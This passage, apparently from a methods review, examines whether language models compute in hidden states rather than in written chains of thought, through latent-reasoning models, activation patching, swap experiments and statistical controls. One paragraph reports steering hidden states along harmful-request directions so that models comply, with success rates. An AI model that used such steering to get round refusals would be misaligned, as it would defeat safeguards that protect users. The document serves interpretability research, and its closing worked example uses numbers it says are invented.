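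The warning also applies to patching. When Kang and colleagues patched the edit into the hidden states one layer at a time, the model mostly followed the edit between layers 5 and 19 and mostly gave the original result at other layers. A text edit and a mid-layer patch can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same step. In Kudo and colleagues' experiment, the patched states also determined the answer despite conflicting with the surrounding text. Their success rates show that the states in a step can control the result, but the model might respond differently if the same change appeared in the text.

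Kang and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the step in the table, which they chose for the detailed tests. Most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. At the step where the model repeats the finished sum, imposing attention patterns from unedited runs made it follow the edit less often. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed text edits much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did, so the size of the problem depends on the model. An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by changing every copy of a number together, but then can't tell which copy the model uses.

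## Comparing models trained to reason without text with models that write

The models in the experiments so far had learned to write out their steps, and researchers had to intervene to find out how much of the work happened outside the written text. Researchers can also train a model not to write steps. If such a model still works in steps, its intermediate results must be in its hidden states. This training may change what the model can do under any prompt, so researchers usually train two more models as new baselines, from the same starting network and on the same problems. One learns to write its steps, and the other learns to give only the answer.

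### Removing the written steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a model to write its steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training text. For 12 × 34, long multiplication gives 48 + 360 = 408. They put the units digit of every number first, so the full training text is "2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4". Once the model could produce all of this, they deleted the first token of the working (the 8) and continued training, then deleted the next one, and so on until nothing was left between the question and the answer. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters.

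| Digits in each number | Trained to answer at once | Steps removed gradually | Trained to write steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The models that scored 0% and 99% on nine-digit numbers have the same layers and produce answers of the same length. The network is therefore capable of the calculation, and the 0% score reflects what that model learned.

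Deng and colleagues point out that written steps show a model how to solve a problem during training and serve as working memory when it answers. Gradually removing the steps keeps the first benefit but loses the second. The model can still compute over several forward passes while it answers, because a product of two nine-digit numbers has up to 18 digits and the model runs a separate pass for each one.

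Gradual removal does less well on GSM8K, where answers are only a token or two long. It raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 13% to 30%, closing 61% of the gap to the model that writes steps, which got 41%. It closed 43% of the gap for Mistral 7B (38% to 51%, against 68% with written steps) and only 7% for Phi-3 3.8B (28% to 31%, against 74%).

### Coconut and CODI

Latent reasoning models give the network back its working memory without the text. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, feeds back the top-layer hidden state instead of the selected token:

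ordinary step: input(t+1) = embedding of the token selected at t

latent step: input(t+1) = h(t)

Here h(t) is the top-layer hidden state at position t. Special tokens mark where the latent steps begin and end, and the model then writes its answer as usual. With six latent steps, GPT-2's layers can run seven times in sequence before the answer begins.

Coconut's training also removes written steps in stages, but puts latent steps in their place. For Janet's problem, the first stage would replace "16 − 3 = 13" with two latent steps and train the model to write "13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18" after them. By the last stage, six latent steps would have replaced the whole chain. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it doesn't require a latent step to contain 13 or anything else a person would recognise as a step.

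CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trains one network on two tasks at once. As the teacher it learns to write the chain and then the answer, and as the student it learns to answer after six latent steps. A third loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". For a network with M layers, this term is

L_match = (1/M) × sum over layers l of |h_teacher(l) − h_student(l)|

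and only the student's side receives the correction. By that colon, the teacher's state reflects everything in the written chain, so the student has to reach a similar state without the text. Shen and colleagues leave the last step out of the training chains, because otherwise the teacher could simply copy the answer from it. Keeping that step lowered GPT-2's GSM8K accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%.

### What the comparison models show

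The table gives GSM8K accuracy for both designs. The Qwen row comes from Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), who retrained Coconut for their paper *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*.

| Study and model | Answers at once | Latent steps | Writes steps | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, Coconut on GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Amos and colleagues, Coconut on Qwen2.5 | 34.1% | 32.7% | 60.5% | −6% |
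| Shen and colleagues, CODI on GPT-2 | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 98% |
| Shen and colleagues, CODI on Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% | 80% |

On Qwen2.5, Coconut did no better than a model trained to answer immediately, so its latent steps probably contributed nothing to its answers. Amos and colleagues used the original code with its default settings, so better tuning might improve its performance. The GPT-2 result is reliable, since another group reproduced it to within 0.1 points.

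The written chains in the GPT-2 and Llama comparisons contained only equations and averaged about 25 tokens, so replacing them with six latent steps and two markers cut the token count by roughly two thirds. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on wordier chains of 62 tokens, it scored 34.8% with written steps and 35.3% with latent ones. The same network can score nine points higher by writing bare equations, which would not be apparent from a study that reported only the wordier chains.

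Even a large gap between the latent model and the direct-answer model is weak evidence that the latent steps carry out the reasoning, because the latent model has also seen worked solutions during training, and that alone may make it better at answering. Hao and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on the Coconut schedule without latent steps, which gave 21.6% accuracy. Replacing the latent steps with fixed pause tokens gave 24.1%. Of Coconut's 17.6-point lead over the direct-answer model, about 5 points therefore came from the training schedule and 2.5 from extra positions, which leaves 10 for passing hidden states forward.

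Even 10 points may overstate what the latent steps contribute. Trained on the slower, token-by-token schedule of Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 30.0% without any latent steps, only 4 points below Coconut. On ProsQA, a logic task that Hao and colleagues designed to reward planning, Coconut scored 97.0% and the model that writes steps scored 77.5%. But the version trained on Coconut's schedule without latent steps scored 95.5%, so nearly all of Coconut's advantage came from the training.

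CODI needs the same kind of check, because its network learns to write chains while the direct-answer model never sees one. Another group therefore used CODI's method to train a single Llama 3.2 1B to work in three modes, selected by control tokens. On GSM8K, the model scored 36.7% when it answered immediately, 41.6% with latent steps and 42.1% with written steps. On MultiArith, a set of easier word problems, it scored 67.8%, 83.3% and 80.4%, respectively.

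Latent steps raise the three-mode model's GSM8K score by 5 points, whereas CODI scores 25 points higher than a separately trained direct-answer model. Much of CODI's published gain may therefore come from learning to write chains. Subtracting one gain from the other wouldn't show how much, because the two studies' written scores differ by 20 points. The three-mode model's latent steps recovered 91% of the small gap between its direct and written scores, but an error of 0.8 points in the latent score alone would change that percentage by 15 points.

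### Finding and swapping an intermediate value

If latent steps stand in for a written chain, they should contain its intermediate results. Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to each latent vector and checked the five most likely tokens for these results. For problems that CODI answered correctly, the expected intermediate results appeared 97% of the time when there was one and 75% when there were three. They also trained GPT-2 to write only these intermediate results as its chain, and that model scored only 34.0%. The latent vectors may hold more than the numbers a person can read from them, though a chain of bare results may also be harder to learn from.

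The group that used the three-mode training tested whether a CODI model uses the intermediate results held in its latent vectors. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more, so the intermediate results are 8 and 16 and the answer is 24. The third latent vector held 8 and the fifth 16. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value didn't change accuracy, but using an average from problems with a different value lowered it.

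The model could also work out part of the answer from the question, so the researchers then hid the question's numbers by replacing the activations over the question with an average across 50 sets of numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in a normal run. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values did equally well, and vectors with different values didn't help. The values in this model's latent steps are therefore enough for it to get some answers right, even when nothing else identifies the problem.

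Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, made a cleaner swap on a task with known intermediate values. They trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply a running value by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. Given 3, 4 and 7, the model has to compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves 42. Given 5, 2 and 7, it has to compute 11 and then 78, which leaves 28. Both problems end with 7, so if the 11 from the second problem replaces the 13 in the first, the model should answer 28.

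They replaced the hidden states at one position at a time. In a separate test, they prevented the answer position from attending to any of the latent steps or their markers except one. The table shows both results.

| Position | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy when only this position is open |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
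| Latent step 3 | not given | 94% |
| Latent step 4 | not given | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |

The high rates at the first three positions are strong evidence that the model calculates with the intermediate value, because merely disrupting the calculation would rarely produce the other problem's exact answer out of 50 possibilities. But the model already has the value at the start marker, before the first latent step. On this two-step problem, the latent steps mostly store a result the model computed while processing the question.

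Latent step 5 must contain a usable copy of the intermediate value, even though swapping its contents almost never changes the answer. When it is the only open position, the model gets 47% right, compared with 3.8% when all positions are closed. The swap rarely changes the answer in a normal run because the answer position can use the copies in earlier steps. An experimenter who swapped only step 5 would probably conclude that it was unused.

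On longer problems, CODI often kept only the last one or two intermediate values. That can be enough when the modulus is 50, because some multiplications erase most of the information about earlier values. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders. With a prime modulus such as 47, no multiplication in the task loses information, so the model has to keep track of the whole sequence.

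Liang and Pan trained both comparison models on sequences of up to 32 numbers. With a modulus of 48, the direct-answer model scored 45.6%, CODI 91.1% and the model that writes steps 100%. With a modulus of 47, the scores were 2.1%, 8.3% and 90.9%. CODI closed 84% of the gap between the other two models with a modulus of 48 but 7% with a modulus of 47, although nothing else changed. On the long problems with a modulus of 50, raising the number of latent steps to 20 did not reliably make the model track more intermediate values. GSM8K problems need only a few steps, so a good GSM8K score is weak evidence of how CODI would do on a long calculation.

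### Disturbing latent and written steps in the same way

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut's latent steps are placeholders, which conflicts with the results of the arithmetic swaps. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason with five latent steps and, for comparison, to write their reasoning. They then swapped the latent steps or the written chains between questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

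| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

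The written model is a good baseline because it shows that the swap is strong enough to change answers. The Coconut models' answers barely changed, so they probably didn't need their latent steps for these questions. The implications for arithmetic are less clear. The models learned to use latent steps on a logic dataset, whereas MMLU mostly tests facts, which a model can often recall without intermediate steps. The study doesn't include a model trained to answer immediately, which would have shown whether latent steps could help on these questions.

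Each MMLU question has four options, so a model that copied its answer from another question's chain would be right about a quarter of the time. Two of the written models fell to almost exactly that level, so they may have copied an answer from the swapped chain without using its reasoning. In an arithmetic version, the experimenter can prevent this by cutting off the last step of each chain before swapping.

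Zhang and colleagues also pushed hidden states along directions that a probe had linked to harmful requests, to make the models comply. On Llama 3 8B this worked in 50% of cases when they changed the written chain and 5% when they changed the latent steps. On Qwen2.5 7B the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%. A written chain usually has far more positions to push than the five latent steps, and there is no particular reason for steps learned on logic problems to encode whether a request is harmful. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than the swap.

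Arithmetic depends more on latent steps than general-knowledge questions do. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent step at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models and counted how many final answers changed. The share of answers that changed reached 10% to 20% or more in several models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but mostly stayed below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Answers generally changed more often in Coconut models than in CODI models built on the same network, and less often in stronger networks.

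Li and colleagues also found that in models trained to write, changing one step mainly affected the next, whereas in latent models the effect often skipped ahead to a late step. Changing a single latent step is therefore a weaker test than changing a single written one, because a later latent step may have received the same information by another route.

Their other measure is easier to misread. They stopped the latent steps early and counted a problem as solved by step k if the model gave the right answer at step k or any earlier step. That total can't fall as k increases. Part of its rise on GSM8K may come from having up to six attempts, much as patch recoverability rises with the number of patches.

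Setting a vector to zero can also harm performance when replacing it with a fixed vector does not. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves with latent steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good moves then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Before and after this training, Kshirsagar replaced the latent vectors with one fixed vector, added noise of matching size, removed them, or set them to zero. The fixed vector and the noise made no difference, and removing the vectors did slight harm. Setting them to zero cut the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after.

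A fixed vector carries no more information about the board than a row of zeros, so the collapse must come from the zeros themselves, probably because they are unlike any input in the network's training data. Some of the changed answers that Li and colleagues counted on GSM8K may have the same cause, though that cause would not readily explain why some steps mattered much more than others.

Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shaped the model's weights during training and that the model makes little use of the latent vectors when it chooses a move. The interventions support the second claim well. Testing the first would require a model trained with the same schedule and rewards but no latent steps, like the version of GPT-2 that Hao and colleagues trained. The available comparison is a model that writes its reasoning and was also trained with reinforcement learning. Its moves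 were legal 52% of the time, but it differs from the latent model in too many ways to isolate the effect of the latent steps.

### Unused, redundant or robust

If disturbing a latent step doesn't change the answer, the model may not use that step, or it may use the step but have the same information elsewhere, either in other latent steps or in the question. The disturbance may also have been too weak to make the step's value unreadable. The chess model's latent vectors look mostly unused, because even removing all of them did little harm. In the model that Liang and Pan studied, step 5 was redundant.

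The easiest way to rule out robustness is to replace a latent state with a valid one from another problem. Adding noise may leave the old value readable, but a swap replaces it with a new value that the model should be able to use. To rule out redundancy, the experimenter has to swap all the latent steps together and hide the numbers in the question.

Applying the same swap to a model that writes its steps helps interpret a null result. The experimenter can replace all of the latent model's steps with those it produced for the second version of Janet's problem, where the answer is $14 instead of $18, and give the written model the chain "16 − 5 = 11, 11 − 4 = 7". Both models still receive the original question. The table is for a latent model that normally answers such problems well.

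| Written model | Latent model | Model trained to answer at once | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | $14 | Less accurate | Both models calculate from their steps |
| $14 | $18 | About as accurate as the latent model | The latent steps are unused |
| $14 | $18 | Much less accurate | The latent model recalculates from the question, using skills it learned from written chains |
| $18 | $18 | About as accurate as both | The problem is too easy to need steps |

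In the third case, the experimenter should also train a model without latent steps on the same chains and schedule. If it matches the latent model, the latent steps were needed only during training, if at all. If it does much worse, the latent model probably uses its latent steps but can rely on the question instead when the two disagree, as GPT-OSS-20B seemed to do when an edit made its written chain contradict itself. Hiding the question's numbers would then make the answer follow the swapped steps.

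## Controls, matched budgets and a worked comparison

Hidden-state interventions have often had advantages over the written chains they are compared with, such as extra attempts, access to the correct answer, or settings tuned on the test questions. Experimenters can remove these advantages by giving both methods the same number of attempts and tokens, the same information about the answer, and the same amount of tuning. Control interventions then show whether an effect depends on what the hidden state contains, and a paired test shows whether the effect is larger than chance would produce.

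### The same number of attempts

If an experimenter tries k patches per question and counts a success when any of them works, the written baseline should be k sampled chains per question, scored by the same rule. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k, but in practice s is unknown and differs between questions. The standard solution is to run n attempts on each question, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. The estimate for that question is

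P̂(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. Suppose that 5 of 20 sampled chains are right and k is 4. The fraction is 1,365 / 4,845, or 28%, so the estimate is 72%. Using c/n = 0.25 for s in the simpler formula gives 68%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

The experimenter has to apply the estimator to each question before averaging. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, four attempts solve 94% of them. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 50%, but four attempts solve only half.

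The same estimator works for existing patching results. Mehrafarin and colleagues ran about 2,750 patches per question on Llama 3.1 8B, and those outcomes could be used to estimate a score for one, ten or a hundred randomly chosen patches. Among the questions that the written chain got wrong, the median patch success rate was 8.1%. At that rate, ten random patches would include at least one success 57% of the time. Judging that result requires knowing how often ten newly sampled chains would include a correct one.

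A fair comparison with a single written chain allows one patch per question, at a location fixed in advance. Mehrafarin and colleagues came close to this when they searched for the relative position and layer that worked on the most questions. Under the two higher token limits they tried, the best single location recovered 71% and 80% of the questions. It lay in the first quarter of the chain, and no single location in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. One patch that reaches 80% closes 94% of Llama's gap between direct answers and written chains, which is far better evidence than a 99.5% success rate over thousands of tries. They picked the location using the same questions they scored, but with 1,319 questions this can hardly have added more than a few points.

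The result fits well with the patches acting as a start signal, because the best ones came from early in the chain and needed the model to have room to write. Late patches did better when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, but only after a search over at least 50 locations.

### The same answer key, length and tuning

Counting a method as correct if any of its k attempts succeeds uses the correct answer to select an attempt. This is fair if patches and chains are scored the same way, but it only measures whether a method can produce the right answer at all. To measure how well each method would answer a new question, the experimenter can score the most common answer among its k attempts. A method that finds the right number once in a hundred attempts scores well when any success counts and badly when the most common answer is scored.

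Interventions that use the answer key earlier need a written baseline with similar access. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked about 185 patches for each direction they built for Llama, so a matching baseline could sample 185 chains and keep any correct one. It would probably score far above the 69% the model gets from one chain.

Token counts should include everything the model generated to make the intervention possible. If a source chain has 172 tokens and ten patched runs average 40 tokens each, the total is 572, or about as many tokens as three written chains. Limits on output length also affect the comparison. Mehrafarin and Konstas capped the chains that supplied the states at 400 tokens and the rotated runs at 128. Both caps were well below the written baseline's limit, so they can't have inflated the result.

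Tuning is easy to overlook because papers often describe only the final setting. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried four weights for the failed states but only one prompt for the written baseline. With four values and 9,120 questions, picking the best weight can't have mattered much, but such selection matters more in small pilot tests. If 16 layers all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of them on 100 questions would score about 59% on average. Researchers should choose every setting on questions kept out of the final test. On those same questions, they should also try as many variants of the written prompt as they try layers and strengths for the intervention.

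### What each control rules out

Each control in the table tests a different alternative explanation for a successful patch.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random vector | Repeats the full search with random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of that size works as well |
| State from a different question | Patches in the matching state from another problem's chain | The state starts written reasoning or changes the format, whatever the problem |
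| State from the same question's direct run | Patches in a state from a run without a chain | The question alone supplies what the patch carries |
| State aimed at a wrong answer | Selects or builds the state with a chosen wrong answer as the target | The answer key put the answer into the state |
| Held-out questions | Chooses layers, positions and strengths on other questions | The settings fit the test questions by chance |
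| Answer-only scoring | Counts a reply only if it gives the answer without steps | The model solved the problem in the text after the patch |

The random control has to cover every attempt in the search, using a new random vector each time. Mehrafarin and colleagues instead ran their random control only on successful patches.

If the control state comes from the same question's direct run, the experimenter should take it from a position other than the last, such as the word "ducks" in the question or the first token of the direct reply. Copying the last position's state onto itself changes nothing, so it is useful only for checking that the code works.

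The control with a different question is the most informative if the experimenter records the model's answer, not just whether it is correct. Suppose the direct run uses Janet's problem, where 9 eggs sell at $2 each, and the patched state comes from a version with 7 eggs left to sell at $3 each, just after the chain has written the 7. A reply of 18 means the model solved its own problem without using a number from the patched state. A reply of 21 is the answer to the other problem. A reply of 14 means the model multiplied the 7 from the patched state by the $2 price in its own question.

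Answer-only scoring can mark a patch as failed even though it did carry the answer, so the experimenter should report the answer-only score beside the ordinary score, and apply answer-only scoring to the direct-answer baseline too.

### Sampling error and paired tests

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 5.3 points at 10% accuracy on 32 questions, and 1.0 point at 85% accuracy on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. The formula fails at 0% and 100% accuracy, where it gives a standard error of zero. A model that gets 0 out of 32 could still have a true accuracy of up to about 11%.

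These errors overstate the uncertainty of most comparisons, because the conditions usually share their questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and this shared variation cancels when the experimenter compares the conditions question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only condition A gets right, and c the number that only condition B gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

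difference = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the conditions were equally good, each of the b + c questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The paired test, McNemar's test, calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. Counting both directions, this probability is 12.5% for a split of 4 to 0 and 0.05% for a split of 12 to 0.

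The unit of analysis throughout is the question, because patches from the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The 65,000 patches in the random control on GSM8K came from only 100 questions. To get a confidence interval for an average over patches, the experimenter should resample whole questions, with all their patches, and recompute the average each time.

### A case with 32 problems

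Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used both a random control and a control from other questions, but their sample was very small. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. One prompt contained an example worked out in steps, and the other contained an example with only an answer. In both, the answer followed the words "The answer is".

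They patched the outputs of *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention, from the written chain into the direct run just after those words. Patching one head at a time had little effect, so they grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all together, about 12 of the model's 336 heads per problem.

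They used two measures, both at the first token of the answer. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the patched run's next-token probabilities and those of the written run. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.693 at most. The other is based on the margin M, the correct token's score minus that of its best rival:

margin recovered = (M_patched − M_direct) / (M_written − M_direct)

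This has the same form as the share of the gap recovered, but it compares scores inside the model rather than accuracies. The table gives the averages.

| Source of the patched activations | Distance from the written run | Margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0% |
| Same question's chain | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Another question's chain | 0.259 | 9.6% |
| Random activations | 0.402 | −0.3% |

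Random activations did not reproduce the effect on either measure. The control was somewhat weaker than it could have been, because it tried one random vector per head, while the real search ranked every head separately for each part of speech. With ten parts of speech in a chain, the real search had 3,360 options and the control had 336. More random tries would probably narrow the difference, but they are unlikely to remove it because it is so large.

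Activations from another question achieved 88% of the reduction in distance, so most of that effect can't depend on the numbers in the problem. They recovered only about half as much of the margin, which suggests that part of the effect on the correct answer does depend on those numbers. However, Dura and colleagues chose the heads for each problem using the same measure they then reported for it, either the distance to that problem's written run or the margin of its correct answer. This favours heads that happen to push towards the right token, even when the activations come from another question. Choosing one set of heads on 16 problems and testing it on the other 16 would prevent this.

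The study doesn't report accuracy after patching, so the share of the gap can't be calculated. Its accuracy table comes from a different experiment, in which Dura and colleagues set the selected heads' outputs to zero. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model still solved, so a lower score means more damage. Reading these figures as accuracy after patching would wrongly suggest that the random control did as well as the real patches, or better. In the row labels, "distance" and "margin" are the measures used to select the heads.

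| Heads set to zero | Bare equations | Direct answers | Written chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 (34.4%) | 10 (31.3%) | 21 (65.6%) |
| Selected with real activations, distance | 3 (9.4%) | 4 (12.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Selected with real activations, margin | 3 (9.4%) | 3 (9.4%) | 2 (6.3%) |
| Selected with another question's activations, distance | 2 (6.3%) | 2 (6.3%) | 3 (9.4%) |
| Selected with another question's activations, margin | 6 (18.8%) | 4 (12.5%) | 2 (6.3%) |
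| Selected with random activations, distance | 6 (18.8%) | 2 (6.3%) | 4 (12.5%) |
| Selected with random activations, margin | 2 (6.3%) | 4 (12.5%) | 9 (28.1%) |
| Same number of heads picked at random | 11 (34.4%) | 5 (15.6%) | 12 (37.5%) |

On bare equations and direct answers, heads selected with random activations mattered about as much as those selected with real ones, with differences of at most three problems in both directions. On written chains, heads selected with real activations mattered more, with 0 problems solved versus 4 in one comparison and 2 versus 9 in the other.

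A paired test on only 32 problems can establish little. Since one of the scores in the first comparison is zero, the split must be 4 to 0, which chance alone would produce 12.5% of the time. For 2 against 9, the probability is between 1.6% and 6.5%, depending on whether the model solved the same problems in both conditions. The comparison with heads picked at random is much clearer, with a split of 12 to 0, so the selected heads are important for writing a correct chain. But the evidence that real activations are needed to find those heads is weak. Dura and colleagues note that random activations may pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

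A drop to zero also doesn't necessarily mean that the model can no longer calculate. On a problem about tiling a room of 2 by 12 feet, the damaged model repeatedly wrote "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. But given "28.0 − 15.0 =", it replied 28.0. The selected heads therefore seem to help with finishing an answer and with basic arithmetic, as Dura and colleagues conclude, and are not specific to chains of thought.

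Another limitation is that the measures cover only the first digit of an answer, because Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits and the study looks only at the first token. In one problem, Paul has 105 books left after selling 137, so he started with 242. A patch could score well by making the first 2 more likely, even if the model went on to write 205.

### A worked comparison with invented numbers

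All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter generates 1,200 three-step word problems like Janet's, uses 200 of them to choose the prompts and the layer for patching, and keeps the other 1,000 for testing. The model always selects the most probable token, and the token limit is high enough that almost no output reaches it. The last number in the reply counts as the answer.

For each problem, the experimenter patches one hidden state into the last position of the direct prompt. That state comes from the result of the second step, before the third step begins. In Janet's problem, it is the state at the "9" in "13 − 4 = 9", so the chain hasn't yet reached 18. The table shows three possible patterns of results, with the mean number of generated tokens in brackets. The answer-only scoring row uses the same patched runs as the row above it.

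| Condition | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12% (2) | 12% (2) | 80% (2) |
| Filler before the answer | 15% (2) | 15% (2) | 81% (2) |
| Written chain | 88% (95) | 88% (95) | 88% (95) |
| Patched, any output | 71% (58) | 66% (5) | 82% (4) |
| Patched, answer-only scoring | 4% | 62% | 80% |
| Random patch, any output | 24% (31) | 6% (4) | 41% (6) |

In pattern 1, the patch closes (71 − 12) / (88 − 12), or 78%, of the gap, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 82%. The random patch closes 16%. Of the 1,000 problems, the model gets 520 right only with the real patch and 50 only with the random one. Accuracy is therefore 47 points higher with the real patch, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the content of the state clearly affects accuracy.

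Under answer-only scoring, however, the patched model scores 4%, which is below the direct-answer baseline. It nearly always writes steps before it reaches the right answer. With states patched in from different problems, it scores 67%, only 4 points less than with the matching states. If 90 problems are right only with the matching state and 50 only with the other, the standard error of that difference is 1.2 points. Only a small part of the effect therefore depends on the problem, which supports claim (c), that the state mainly gives a signal to start reasoning.

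When token budgets are matched, the patch does worse than a written chain. A prompt that asks for bare equations produces a chain of about the same length, 55 tokens, and reaches 84% accuracy. With patches at ten locations per problem, at least one succeeds on 94% of the problems, compared with 97% for ten sampled chains, 88% for a single chain and 70% for ten random vectors.

The filler condition shows why the test should be paired. Filler raises accuracy from 12% to 15%. The model solves 55 problems only with filler and 25 only without it. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which makes the gain borderline. The paired standard error is 0.9 points, and if filler made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand times. The gain is real, but much too small to explain the patched score.

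In pattern 2, the patched model gives the right answer immediately on 62% of the problems, and random vectors don't help. The state must therefore supply something the model uses in the calculation, which rules out a bare start signal. The results fit both claim (b), that the model works out each step as it writes, and claim (d), that hidden states hold results missing from the text. The state may contain only the subtotal the chain has just written, leaving one multiplication for the layers above it.

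The experimenter can separate these claims by pasting the first two written steps into the direct prompt. If that also gives about 62%, the text is enough to explain the effect, and claim (b) is the simpler account. If it gives only 20%, the state holds something useful that the model can't easily get from the text. Patching between different problems also helps separate the claims. In the version of Janet's problem with 7 eggs at $3, a reply of 14 suggests that the state carried a subtotal, which supports claim (b). A reply of 21 shows that the state carried more than the subtotal, though it could have carried the price and left the multiplication for later layers.

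Chains with a wrong subtotal provide the strictest test of claim (d). Suppose 60 of the 1,000 chains have a wrong subtotal by the end of the second step, such as 10 eggs instead of 9. If the patch immediately gives the right answer on 30 of those problems, while direct answers and states from different problems each get 3 right, the written subtotal can't be the source of those answers. If the patch gets only 4 right, most of its success on the other problems probably came from subtotals already written in the chain.

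In pattern 3, the model already answers 80% of the problems directly, so the gap is only 8 points. The patch closes a quarter of it, but a one-point change in the patched score would move that share by 12.5 percentage points. The high direct score makes claim (a), that the answer is ready before the first step, plausible but doesn't prove it. A model that can answer directly may still delay the calculation when it is going to write a chain, as Kudo and colleagues found.

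To test claim (a), the experimenter should take the state from the last token of the chain-of-thought prompt, before the model has written anything. A state from a different problem should then produce that problem's answer at once. Testing claim (d) would require harder problems, perhaps with six steps, that the model usually fails to solve without writing out its reasoning.
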